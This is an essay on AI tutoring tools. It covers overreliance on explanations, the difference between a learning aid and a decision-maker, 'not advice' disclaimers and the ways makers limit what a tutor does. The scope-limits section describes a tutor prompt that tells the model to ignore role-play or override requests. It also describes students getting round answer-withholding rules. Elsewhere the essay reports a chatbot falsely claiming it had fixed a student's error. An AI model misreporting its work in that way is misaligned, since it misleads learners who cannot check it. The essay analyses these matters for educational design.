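Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also discouraged questions, which are one of the main ways a pupil could uncover a tutor's mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but only 27.6% did when it included one.

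Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and relevant, which isn't always true of the links language models supply.

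Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions evidently helped some participants reject the wrong answer, but most still accepted it. With only three such questions, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

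In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud. Nine thought its replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers, some of them because the replies came in steps. Three people, all of whom knew a lot about language models, rejected this idea. The step-by-step format may therefore lead people to assume that an explanation is faithful, as well as making its answer more persuasive.

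### Written reasons or highlighted words

*AI Knows Best?* (Eason Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of explanation in a task where nobody can check the answer by calculation. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 novices to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone received guidelines under which "good job" is weak and praise for a specific effort is better. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers arranged for the label to be right on 16 of every 20 examples. Participants saw some labels alone, some with a written reason, some with the relevant words highlighted, and some with both.

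When GPT-4's label was wrong, participants gave the wrong judgement at these rates:

| What participants saw | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlighting and written reason | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Both groups got about half of these examples wrong without help, so the label's influence is the increase in errors above that level. Written reasons significantly increased overreliance (accepting an output when it is wrong), but highlighting did not. This may be because highlighting only shows people which words to consider, whereas a written reason also includes a judgement about them.

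Written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct labels. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) calls this a fundamental trade-off in the design of explanations. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both increased the time tutors spent on each example, from about 6 seconds with a label alone to 10 to 12 seconds.

Novices were slightly more accurate overall than tutors, at 74.7% compared with 71.2%, because they more often followed the label, which was right 80% of the time. Both groups were less accurate than the label itself. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since a written reason for calling praise effective doesn't let anyone verify that it is. It also shows that expertise doesn't guarantee better use of a program's advice, at least among tutors whose average age was 22 and on a task like this, which differs from detecting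 errors while teaching real pupils.

### Counting the errors that nobody notices

If a tutor gives N explanations, a share e of them are wrong, and learners detect a share d of the wrong ones, the number of errors that pass unnoticed is

N × e × (1 − d).

If a tutor gets 2% of 1,000 explanations wrong, it makes 20 errors. At the 15% detection rate from the statistics study, learners would miss 17 of them.

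Error rates vary widely. In a trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM, or about 0.1%. If learners detected 15% of errors, roughly one error per 1,000 messages would go unnoticed. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) reports on children who asked Gemini for help with Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. In 1,170 classroom cases, Gemini missed an existing mistake 371 times and diagnosed a nonexistent one 48 times, so about 36% of its assessments were wrong. At the same 15% detection rate, about 304 errors per 1,000 assessments would go unnoticed. The children's actual detection rate may have been quite different, since they could run their programs and see the results.

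When learners catch so few errors, a maker gains more by reducing errors than by asking learners to watch for them. Halving the error rate halves the number of unnoticed errors, but doubling learners' detection rate from 15% to 30% reduces that number by less than a fifth. An automatic judge that lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, as in the previous section's example, would reduce unnoticed errors from about 42 in 1,000 explanations to about 4.

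The formula treats the error rate e and the detection rate d as independent, but people may check less as a tutor becomes more reliable. Suppose a tutor gets 4% of its explanations wrong and users catch half of those errors, so 20 errors per 1,000 explanations go unnoticed. If an update halves the error rate but users then check less and catch only 15% of errors, 17 per 1,000 still go unnoticed.

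The formula also leaves out false alarms. A pupil who rejects everything the tutor writes will never miss an error, but she won't learn from its correct explanations either. Fok and Weld consider it sensible for a learner who is right 60% of the time to accept the answer of a program that is almost always right. This is good advice for someone who only needs an answer, but a pupil preparing for an exam needs to learn to find it without the tutor. Her own attempts are therefore useful even when they are less accurate than the program's.

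### Checks a novice can do

A good check for a novice requires less knowledge than the solution does. Substituting the answer into the original equation often meets this condition in school algebra, though it tests only the answer. To test the method, a pupil can try it on a case where she already knows the result. Suppose a tutor says to undo a 25% discount by adding 25% to the sale price. A £100 jacket with 25% off costs £75, and adding 25% to that gives £93.75 instead of £100, so she can tell the method is wrong without knowing the right one.

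Estimation catches large errors. The original price must be more than £60, so £45 is impossible. It must also be well under £120, since a quarter off £120 leaves £90. But a rough estimate won't distinguish £75 from £80, so it would miss the most tempting mistake in this problem.

A pupil can also write down her own answer before opening the tutor. If the two answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before they have formed a view tend to anchor on it. In a discrete mathematics course with 148 students, Chen found that students who used a chatbot more had lower exam scores, while those who made more use of a tool that reviewed proofs they had already written did not. Chen points out that struggling students may have used the chatbot more.

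Practice in explaining may help too. Chen had 92 adults practise calculus for an hour. Some explained their reasoning in their own words and got feedback from a language model. This group later scored about 12 percentage points higher than people who had practised without explaining on questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve it. They had done only about 17 practice problems, compared with 59 for the others. Noticing that something is missing is also useful for judging a tutor's explanations, but Chen did not test whether the skill carries over.

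A second source helps if it is independent and the pupil can understand it. A worked example in a textbook is better than asking the same chatbot again, because the chatbot can repeat its mistake. The statistics learners had a textbook and search engines and still missed most errors, so a source also has to be easy to consult when it is needed. For example, a tutor could link its explanation to the relevant textbook page.

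In programming, a learner can check an explanation by running the code. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes students whose chatbot contradicted the program that tested their solutions. After several failed attempts at one exercise, the chatbot told a student that the faulty code in the exercise had no errors, so there was nothing to solve. Another student couldn't understand an error message, and the chatbot claimed to have fixed the error. Both had an outside check that could expose the chatbot's mistake, but a novice has to know to trust a failed test over a confident explanation, and even then the test may not show her what to change.

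### Law, essays and course advice

In some subjects, a novice has no such test. Researchers at the University of Wollongong had students answer law questions with SmartTest, a chatbot that gives immediate feedback. When the questions asked students to apply the law to a situation, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one instance of inaccurate or misleading feedback. With simpler short-answer questions, the share was 6% to 27%. A student can look up a statute to see whether the chatbot has quoted it correctly, but she has no comparable way to check whether the statute applies to the facts, because that is what she is trying to learn.

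The same is true of much feedback on essays. A beginner told that a paragraph contains no evidence may not know whether that kind of essay needs evidence at that point.

Even an expert can't test the course recommendation in advance, because how the student does will also depend on things nobody knows yet, such as her health and her teacher. Fok and Weld describe a program that presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. A tool could show how earlier students with similar marks did in both courses, along with the student's latest work on fractions. Her family could then compare the courses, provided the records were accurate and those students were similar to her in the ways that matter. She could also try some early problems from the higher course, which would show whether she can manage them now, but not how she would do by the end of the year.

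## The difference between a learning aid and a decision-maker

A learning aid is a tool whose output a learner uses to practise or understand something, and which doesn't determine her standing. A decision-maker is a tool whose output determines, or strongly shapes, a grade, placement, admission or other consequence for a person. If a tool recommends that a student take the lower of two courses, a family that doubts the recommendation can ignore it as long as the choice is theirs. But if the school's software automatically enrols her in the recommended course, she ends up there whether or not anyone believes the tool's reason.

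Whether a tutor is a learning aid or a decision-maker depends on how people use its output, so the same program can be both. Suppose it marks a pupil's answer of £75 as wrong during practice. She tries again, and the mark has no other effect. If her school counts the tutor's marks towards her grade, the program is helping to decide that grade.

It is harder to say when an output "strongly shapes" a decision that a person formally makes. Comparing what the person would decide under opposite recommendations is a better test than counting how often they agree with the tool, because the two might have agreed anyway. Suppose an adviser would place 80 of 100 borderline students in the lower course if the tool recommended it for all of them, but only 30 if it recommended the higher course for all of them. The tool then determines where at least 50 students go, even though the adviser formally makes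 every decision. If he would place the same 80 in the lower course either way, the tool has no influence.

A product's role depends on how people use it, whatever its maker says. Lumi Tutor's *AI Disclosure & AI Use Policy* calls the service "an educational aid, not a replacement for a qualified teacher, professional, or parent". That is how the maker wants families to use it, but a school can use a chatbot differently. New America's *The AI College* (2026) reports on Maestro University, a for-profit college that replaced its instructors with a chatbot. A chatbot could do all of a college's teaching and still be a learning aid if people set and marked the exams, because it wouldn't be making decisions about students.

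### Leaving the work to the student

One argument for building learning aids is that people learn to solve problems by solving them. A tool that supplies the solution takes away that practice, so a tutor should guide the student and let her solve the problem herself.

In Fortune (2026), economists at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse describe testing Macro Buddy, a customised version of ChatGPT that guided macroeconomics students through their reasoning instead of giving direct answers. Students who combined it with peer discussion scored higher on exams than students who worked alone. The discussion may have produced some or all of the difference.

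*Designing Guided AI Systems to Foster Problem-Solving and Reflection in Computing Education* (Farooque, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a "guided learning partner" for a discrete mathematics course of 300 to 350 students. The tool gives prompts and hints but no full solutions. The logs cover 104 students, and about three-quarters of the 88 who answered a survey found the prompts helpful. In 12% of sessions, a student gave a wrong answer, took a hint and then got the answer right.

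Farooque and colleagues conclude that students used the system to reason rather than to get answers. But the system was designed to withhold answers, so the logs can't show which use the students would have preferred. The study also did not measure whether they learned more.

Even if the argument about practice is right, it is only a reason for a tutor to withhold answers, not a reason to keep the tutor out of decisions about a student's standing. An exam leaves all the work to the student and then determines her grade. A tutor could likewise give no answers, monitor her work and report a score that places her in the lower course.

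### Correcting mistakes before they cost anything

A second argument is about the price of errors:

1. Nothing about a learner's standing depends on a practice exercise.
2. So there is time to correct a tutor's mistake before it costs her anything.
3. So a tutor used for practice can be allowed more mistakes than a tool that grades or places students.

Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdvisorX* that inaccurate academic advice can delay a student's graduation, which is much worse than a wrong line in the solution to a practice problem.

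But having time to correct a mistake doesn't mean that anyone will. The learners who used the faulty statistics chatbot reported few of its errors. A teacher who goes over the same problems the next day might catch many more. A pupil who studies alone may not find out about a mistake until she gets her exam mark. The argument therefore depends on what happens after the practice session, which the tutor's maker usually doesn't control.

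### Someone who can answer for the result

A student placed in a lower course may want to know why, to object, and to have the placement changed if her objection is good. An adviser can explain the placement, reconsider it, and take the blame if it was bad. A program can't take that responsibility, so it should only help a person make the decision.

AdvisorX, a chatbot for academic advising, uses this division of labour. When a student sends a question, the system looks up university policies, course information and the student's profile, then drafts an answer. An adviser receives the draft with a one-line summary, a list of sources and a note about any missing information. Nothing reaches the student until the adviser approves it. Jiang and colleagues compare AdvisorX with seven earlier systems. Only one of those involves an adviser, whom it emails when a student asks for a human.

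Eight advisers at a private US university tried AdvisorX on four questions. One question came from a student at risk of failing a course. Most advisers judged AdvisorX's draft reply accurate but still preferred to answer the student themselves. They thought the student needed contact with a person, which a more accurate draft would not provide.

However, a person can be responsible in name only. An adviser who approves every draft without reading it takes the blame, but the program has determined the advice. If she checks every source, she may lose the time the tool was meant to save. One of the eight advisers said that if every response needs verification, "it didn't help me at all".

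Who is responsible also matters. Disclaimers often name the user, who will bear the consequences of bad advice. But she asked because she didn't know the answer, so she is badly placed to explain or defend it.

### Fewer duties for the maker

Makers also have a more self-interested reason to call a tool educational or informational, since doing so can reduce their legal duties and liability. OROKAI, a small cryptocurrency project, is unusually open about this in its *Boundaries and Responsible Use of AI (Disclaimer)*. Its AI agent considers a user's goals and risk tolerance, labels one option the "best match" and gives reasons that begin "Recommended because", but the project classes these suggestions as information, not investment advice.

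A table under the heading "Why 'Informational Only' Matters" lists what would follow if the agent were "advisory". OROKAI would need an investment adviser's licence, have to act in the client's best interest, and be liable for losses caused by bad advice. Under its "informational" approach, users make their own decisions, and the assessment of whether an investment suits them becomes an "optional profile for personalization". The table shows that the motive exists, but one small project can't show how common it is.

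A regulator in India rejected such a description in a case that involved human teachers and no AI. In December 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order against the Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy, which sold courses on the stock market. According to SEBI's *Order in the matter of Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy Private Limited*, the founder had been sending participants the names of particular shares, with price targets. Registered advisers must meet standards of education and experience and give advice that suits each client's risk profile. SEBI wrote that the academy had avoided all these requirements by acting as an adviser without registering.

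Mudgill (2025), in *'Victim of regulatory vacuum'*, reports that the academy denied giving investment advice or recommendations. On appeal, it argued that its courses were purely educational. Mint's *SAT upholds Sebi case against Avadhut Sathe* reports that the tribunal found enough evidence for the case to continue but cut the deposit SEBI had demanded.

In October 2026, SEBI's final order directed the academy and its founder to refund about 5.46 billion rupees in fees. Mint's *Sebi bars Avadhut Sathe, academy from markets, imposes ₹11.5 crore penalty* reports that SEBI found their activities went beyond financial education. Business Standard's *Sebi orders Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy and its founder to refund* reports that they also gave advice without assessing whether it suited the recipients. The case is good evidence that a business can describe itself as educational while avoiding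 the duties that come with giving advice, but weaker evidence that the academy chose the description to avoid them.

### What "not advice" means

A "not advice" disclaimer describes a tool's role, and that description can be false. *AI Advisor Disclaimers and Limitations*, published by the personal finance company Origin, promises "smart, personalized recommendations" from a tool trained to mimic a certified financial planner, then adds that the tool is not a licensed adviser. It may well be true that the tool has no licence, but what it gives are still recommendations.

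An instruction to the model is different because it can change what the user receives. In one test, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, had a language model explain financial terms as if to an eight-year-old. The system prompt instructed the model to act as a financial literacy teacher and not to give financial advice "under any circumstances". The model could still give advice, but the teaching role was at least part of its task.

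A disclaimer can also identify who will take responsibility. In *Can AI Give Financial Advice* (2025), the software company JIFFY.ai describes its FinleyAI as "never a discretionary decision-maker". It adds that a licensed adviser supervises the tool and that people review every regulated action. If this is accurate, someone is accountable for the advice. OROKAI, by contrast, tells users that they are responsible for their own decisions.

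Tutor makers could have the same motive as OROKAI, especially in the EU, where a system's legal classification depends on its intended purpose. But Lumi Tutor's wording could equally come from an honest wish that parents not rely on the tutor too much. Either way, we can find out whether the description is accurate by looking at what happens to the children who use the tutor.

### Scores and school reports

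Suppose a tutor opens the next unit only when a pupil gets nine out of ten questions right. If she gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, and the tutor marks perfectly, her chance of passing is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74.

If the tutor wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, her chance falls to about 41%. If she gets three attempts, each with new questions, it rises to about 79%. In every case the score is used to decide what she can study next, but a ten-minute delay hardly matters. If the school uses completed units to choose pupils for an advanced class, the same marking errors could keep her out of that class.

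A tutor's feedback can later become part of a decision. Suppose the tutor wrongly tells the pupil who answered £75 that she doesn't understand percentages. During practice, she can reply that she misread the question. But if her teacher copies the diagnosis into a school report, next year's teacher, who will see neither the question nor her reply, may use it to place her in a lower group.

A teacher who copies a program's diagnosis into a report becomes responsible for checking it. The program hasn't changed, and its maker may know nothing about the report. Cohn and colleagues found that models diagnose conceptual gaps too readily, so this check is particularly necessary.

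### A college chatbot

Academic-advising chatbots often make no formal decisions but can still affect what happens to a student. For The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026), reporters tested chatbots at several community colleges. When they asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot in Spanish whether a student needs a Social Security number to enrol, it directed them to the registrar's office to update their number. When they asked in English, it talked about financial aid. The college still decides who can enrol, but a student who concludes that she needs a number may never apply.

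That chatbot draws on questions and answers that staff maintain, so its failure isn't evidence about language models. Santa Monica College's chatbot, which uses ChatGPT and the college's website, answered most questions successfully. Esau Tovar, the dean of enrolment services, wrote that it "was never designed to address all aspects of the student journey". Bryan Hartanto, an international student there, called it a useful starting point but said he would still rely on people, because inaccurate guidance could jeopardise his visa.

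Such a chatbot's influence on the outcome therefore depends partly on the student's alternatives. Hartanto can confirm its answer before acting on it, but a student who asks at midnight before a deadline may have to act without doing so. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) makes the related point that factual reliability matters in advising tools, not just fluency or structure.

Facts don't settle every question students ask. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 recommended majors to undecided students. Human advisers rated the recommendations favourably, but GPT-4 chose the same major as the adviser for only a third of students. A family that sees a sensible recommendation for the lower mathematics course can't infer that another adviser would agree.

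### Investment lessons and the hospital ward

A learner using an investment tutor may buy something soon after the lesson. A survey by Northern Kentucky University, reported in ConsumerAffairs' *College students are turning to AI for money advice*, found that 71% of college students believed AI had improved their financial literacy and helped them save money. These are the students' own impressions, but they suggest many students act on what they learn.

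It can be hard to prove that a lesson caused a purchase. SEBI examined 34 of the academy's recommendations and found that participants had traded after 33 of them. But in one group of 144 people, it found only three who bought shares in Hindustan Copper after a message about it. The real number may be higher, because SEBI could identify only some of the participants' accounts. After other messages, participants placed both buy and sell orders, and some of them would probably have traded anyway.

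SEBI distinguishes education from advice largely by whether the teacher recommends particular securities. That test covers the academy's messages, but a learner can also lose money because of a false fact. According to Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance*, the comparison site PsyFi Money asked chatbots for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency, and Claude's answer included the false claim that the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA. The same claim in a lesson on how exchanges work would not be a recommendation, but a beginner could still open an account because of it.

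A medical tutor can affect someone who has never used it. Suppose a medical student is revising drug doses, and an exercise asks for the dose for a 20 kg child at 15 mg per kilogram. The correct answer is 300 mg. If the tutor gives 3,000 mg, she may lose a mark. If she asks the same question about a patient on a hospital ward, the same mistake could lead to a tenfold overdose unless a doctor, nurse or pharmacist catches it.

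The tutor may be unable to distinguish the two situations, because the student could type the same words in both. A label such as "for education only" doesn't help the child if the student acts on the answer. On the ward, the tutor is a decision-maker to the extent that its answer determines the dose. The hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on how the student describes her question.

### "Only a learning aid"

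A learning aid's explanations still need to be verified, even though the tool makes no decisions about the learner. Explanations are supposed to change what she believes, and she keeps those beliefs after the session ends. A wrong explanation can therefore harm her even if no one uses it to make a decision about her.

The inference holds in some settings. A hint such as "What percentage of the original price is left?" contains almost no claim that could be false. If a tutor gives £75 for the jacket and the exercise requires the pupil to take 25% off that answer, she discovers the mistake within a minute. An earlier check would add little in either case.

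It fails when the pupil accepts the wrong method and the lesson moves on. She may add the percentage back in her next exam, which does settle something about her standing, although the tutor has no part in the marking. Suppose each piece of marked work before the exam has an independent 30% chance of exposing the misconception. After three pieces, the chance that she still has it is

0.7³ ≈ 0.34.

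About a third of such misconceptions would reach the exam, even with three opportunities to correct them.

A learner may hold some beliefs for years before testing them. In a test by the AI company Saturn, described in Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*, one model invented a rule that graduates could stop their student loan payments by moving abroad. In fact, moving could increase the monthly payments. A student who reads the invented rule in a lesson on personal finance has no reason to question it until she moves, and by then she may have forgotten where she learned it. She also can't tell from the explanation's tone that the rule is false. Andrew Lo, a professor quoted by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), says that language models deliver good and bad financial advice "with the same pleasant and convincing affect".

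A maker that can't check everything should start with general methods and rules, because learners will use them again. The mistaken rule "add the percentage back" gives a wrong answer for every discounted price, while a wrong price for one jacket affects only one exercise. The maker should also give priority to stored explanations that many pupils will see, because one review before the first lesson can keep a mistake from reaching any of them.

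## How tutoring products limit what the tutor does

A chatbot will usually solve an exercise if a pupil asks it to, so a maker that wants pupils to do the work themselves has to restrict the tutor. Such restrictions are called scope limits, a term that also covers restrictions on who may use a tool and for which subjects. Some scope limits are only instructions to the model, which doesn't always follow them. Others are built into the surrounding software, such as a setting that only a school can change.

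### Instructions and study modes

The simplest limit is a paragraph in the system prompt. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the prompt they wrote for GPT Tutor, a mathematics tutor that ran on GPT-4. The prompt instructs the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and "in no circumstances" to provide the full solution. It also tells the model to ignore requests to role-play or to override these instructions.

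An instruction like this makes a full solution less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a tutor refuses 98% of requests for the answer. A pupil who asks in ten separate conversations will get it at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Companies can also train a model to behave like a tutor. Heymans reports that Google found better prompting was not enough, so it trained a family of teaching models, LearnLM, and built their abilities into Gemini before launching Guided Learning. When OpenAI launched study mode, it also planned to train the behaviour into its main models. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

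A pupil rarely needs to get around the model's tutoring behaviour, because she can switch study mode off. In ChatGPT on the web, she does this by deleting the Study icon with the backspace key. Parents whose account is linked to a teenager's can set "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces, which are for educational institutions, can require the mode. But neither setting covers Projects (which keep related chats and files together) or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), so a student may still get an ordinary answer there.

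Gemini users also select Guided Learning themselves, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced Claude's learning mode, which works within Claude's Projects. Salman's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, a guide for students at Northeastern University, describes the mode as ready-made instructions that users can edit, so a student could presumably delete the instruction to withhold answers. Claude also had a Learning style, but users now have to install it as a "skill" and activate it, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*.

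Withholding answers is built into Khanmigo rather than offered as an optional mode. Khan Academy advertises that the tutor makes learners solve problems "without giving you direct answers". But a pupil who wants the answer can open another chatbot, and *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) points out that most students have free access to unrestricted ones when they study unsupervised.

### Stored solutions and course material

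If a teacher supplies the solution, the model only has to choose hints and judge the student's replies. For each exercise, GPT Tutor's prompt contained at least one correct solution and a list of common mistakes with suggested responses. One exercise was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers' notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps that lead to it. If a student said that the original line had a slope of 2, the model was supposed to warn her that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope. For the jacket problem, the notes would contain 60 / 0.75 = 80 and a warning that some students add 25% to 60 instead.

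Bastani and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 without such notes for the answers to 57 exercises, ten times each, and only 51% of the replies were correct. Most of the errors were in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic. Current models are more reliable on school problems, but a stored solution still protects pupils from the models' occasional errors.

This protection depends on the notes being right, and a mistake in them affects every pupil who asks for a hint. The prompt that Bastani and colleagues print wrongly introduces the exercise on parallel lines as part of a lesson on conditional propositions, though that mistake was probably harmless. The protection also disappears when a pupil brings her own homework, because the model then has to work from its own solution.

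A maker can also restrict a tutor to course material. The software finds relevant passages in a textbook or a teacher's files, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. Gemini users can type "@OpenStax" to draw on OpenStax textbooks, but Google currently offers this only in English, in the United States, to adults who aren't signed in with a school account, so the pupils who might benefit most can't use it. Students can upload a worksheet or textbook page to ChatGPT's study mode, although OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may miss something in the file.

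Adding passages to the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the model may still use a method the course doesn't teach or add a false claim that isn't in the textbook. If the teacher's files include an answer key, a pupil may be able to get the tutor to reveal the answers.

### Modules, attempts and subjects

A tutor should be willing to explain what a percentage is but not to give away the jacket's original price. Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance*, argue that a single prompt can't reliably handle such different requests. In their system, MALA, a language model classifies each message and passes it to one of four modules, each with its own prompt:

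- The hint module helps a student start or continue. The model first works out, in text the student doesn't see, how small a hint would be enough.
- The explanation module gives short explanations of concepts.
- The feedback module has a sample solution. It reasons about the student's attempt and classifies it as correct, partly correct or incorrect before it writes a reply.
- The fallback module handles everything else, including attempts to get round the rules.

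Requests for the solution go to the hint module. In one of the researchers' own tests, the module kept refusing to give the solution even when the user claimed he would otherwise fail the course.

This design can fail if the classifier chooses the wrong module. A pupil could ask for "a worked example" of finding the price of a £60 jacket after a 25% discount, and the explanation module might solve the whole problem. Gabelmann and colleagues expect some advanced students to try this. Since MALA records which module handled each message, a teacher could find the module that gave the answer and change its prompt without affecting the others. In a three-week trial in a university statistics course, 62 users tried MALA, but the study didn't measure whether they learned more.

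An attempt-first rule requires a pupil to try the problem before getting help. GPT Tutor had such a rule in its prompt. Software can enforce it more strictly by locking the solution until the pupil submits something, but then the maker has to decide what counts as an attempt. A pupil can type "idk" if the box accepts any text, or 1 if it accepts only numbers. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, a summary of a webinar on Khanmigo, mentions frequent replies of "IDK" and "bro IDK". A model could judge whether the attempt is genuine, but it will sometimes reject an attempt from a pupil who really is stuck.

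Age limits usually depend on the account. Parents can turn Gemini on or off for a child under 13 through Google's Family Link app, but a child who borrows a parent's phone will probably get the parent's settings.

To keep to subject limits, a tutor has to recognise what a question is about. Khan Academy asks learners to keep their conversations with Khanmigo to educational topics, and its rules for AI features ask them not to let AI make decisions for them. "Which mathematics course should I take?" is an educational question, but it also asks the tutor to help make a decision. A maker could instruct the tutor to refer that question to a school adviser, but the student might then ask whether she is good enough at fractions for the higher course and get much the same recommendation.

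### Evidence on withholding answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built GPT Tutor for a trial they report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a later version of their paper. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

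The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with GPT Tutor, or with GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat with no teachers' notes and no rule against giving the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two tutors are the average without AI plus each tutor's estimated effect. Compared with books and notes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students who used GPT Tutor nevertheless thought they had done significantly better on the exam, and those who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

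GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, withheld the answer and had the teachers' solutions. The trial can't directly separate the effects of these two differences. GPT Base students might have done badly in the exam because its mistakes had misled them, or because they had copied its answers instead of practising. If its mistakes had misled them, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the exercises GPT Base often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this for errors in reasoning, and only a weak sign of it for errors in arithmetic. Students also most often just asked GPT Base for the answer. Copying therefore seems the more likely cause, and students had a reason to copy because practice scores counted towards their grades.

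An experiment at Microsoft suggests that seeing a full explanation isn't harmful in itself (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023, *Math Education with Large Language Models*). About 1,200 people practised high-school mathematics problems. Some had to try each problem before seeing the answer, and others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Everyone then solved similar problems without help.

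People who saw explanations learned more than those who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first, but explanations also helped people who saw them before trying. In a talk about the experiment, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, described a version of GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. It suggested easier strategies, such as choosing a value for a number the problem leaves unspecified. Kumar and colleagues saw some sign that its explanations helped a little more than ordinary GPT-4 explanations.

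Kumar and colleagues compared an explanation with a bare answer, while Bastani and colleagues compared a chatbot with no chatbot. The students in the second study, in Turkey, could take the answer and skip the explanation, and most of their messages suggest that they wanted to. Pardos and Bhandari also found that complete solutions helped people learn, provided the solutions were correct. Together, these results support making students try first more than they support never showing them a solution.

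All of this research used models that are now old. A current version of GPT Base would make far fewer mistakes, so students who copied its answers would earn higher practice scores, but they would still miss the practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. This fits the idea that accuracy isn't the main problem, although both of those models are old too.

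Newer evidence on withholding answers is indirect. The think tank FutureEd describes "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a June 2026 working paper not yet peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports on an AI-supported mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that prohibited the AI from giving answers. The researchers conclude that such a design can help students manage their own learning. But the programme also emphasised strategy and reflection, so the prohibition may have contributed little to the result.

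### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education now asks for most of these limits in *Generative AI*, its guidance on product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department first published the guidance in January 2025 and added standards on cognitive development on 19 January 2026.

A supplier should state the product's intended purpose, its subject and the age of its learners. It should choose the product's use cases from a list that includes personal tutors, automated marking, and research and writing aids. If it adds a feature, it should review the purpose and indicate any change in use, such as when a mathematics tutor begins to recommend courses.

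Under the new standards, tutoring products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps, add detail gradually, and ask the learner to try a first step or explain what she understands. They should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material. They don't define a genuine attempt, so each maker has to decide how the product should treat a reply such as "idk".

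Switching from coaching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily should also take some effort or require a teacher's approval. Turning off study mode by deleting an icon with the backspace key takes almost no effort. A ChatGPT Edu workspace that requires study mode comes closer to the standard, but students could still get around it by using a Project or a GPT.

Finally, products should track how often learners try to have the tutor think for them, which the standards call cognitive offloading. Teachers should see both how often learners ask for this and how often the tutor does it. Suppose a pupil asks for a full solution in 12 of 20 exercises and gets one in 3. The 60% request rate mainly reflects how she studies, while the 15% delivery rate shows how often the tutor's limit failed.

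The examples of offloading include pasting text into an answer box, accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer, and clicking a button to reveal a solution. A pupil who has finished the jacket problem may reasonably click that button to check her work. Unless the software records whether she tried first, the report to her teacher will count the click the same way as copying.

Under the same guidance, suppliers should show that users can understand how a product makes decisions. This is hard to do while keeping the solution hidden, because a pupil who sees only hints can't tell what solution they came from.

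### A hint from a wrong solution

Suppose the tutor's hidden solution to the jacket problem is the wrong one, 60 × 1.25 = 75. If the tutor showed this solution, anyone could see the instruction to add 25% back and test it on a £100 jacket. A tutor that gives hints might instead ask the pupil for 25% of £60. When she answers £15, it asks how she could use that amount to get back to the original price. She adds it to £60 and gets £75, and the tutor tells her she is right.

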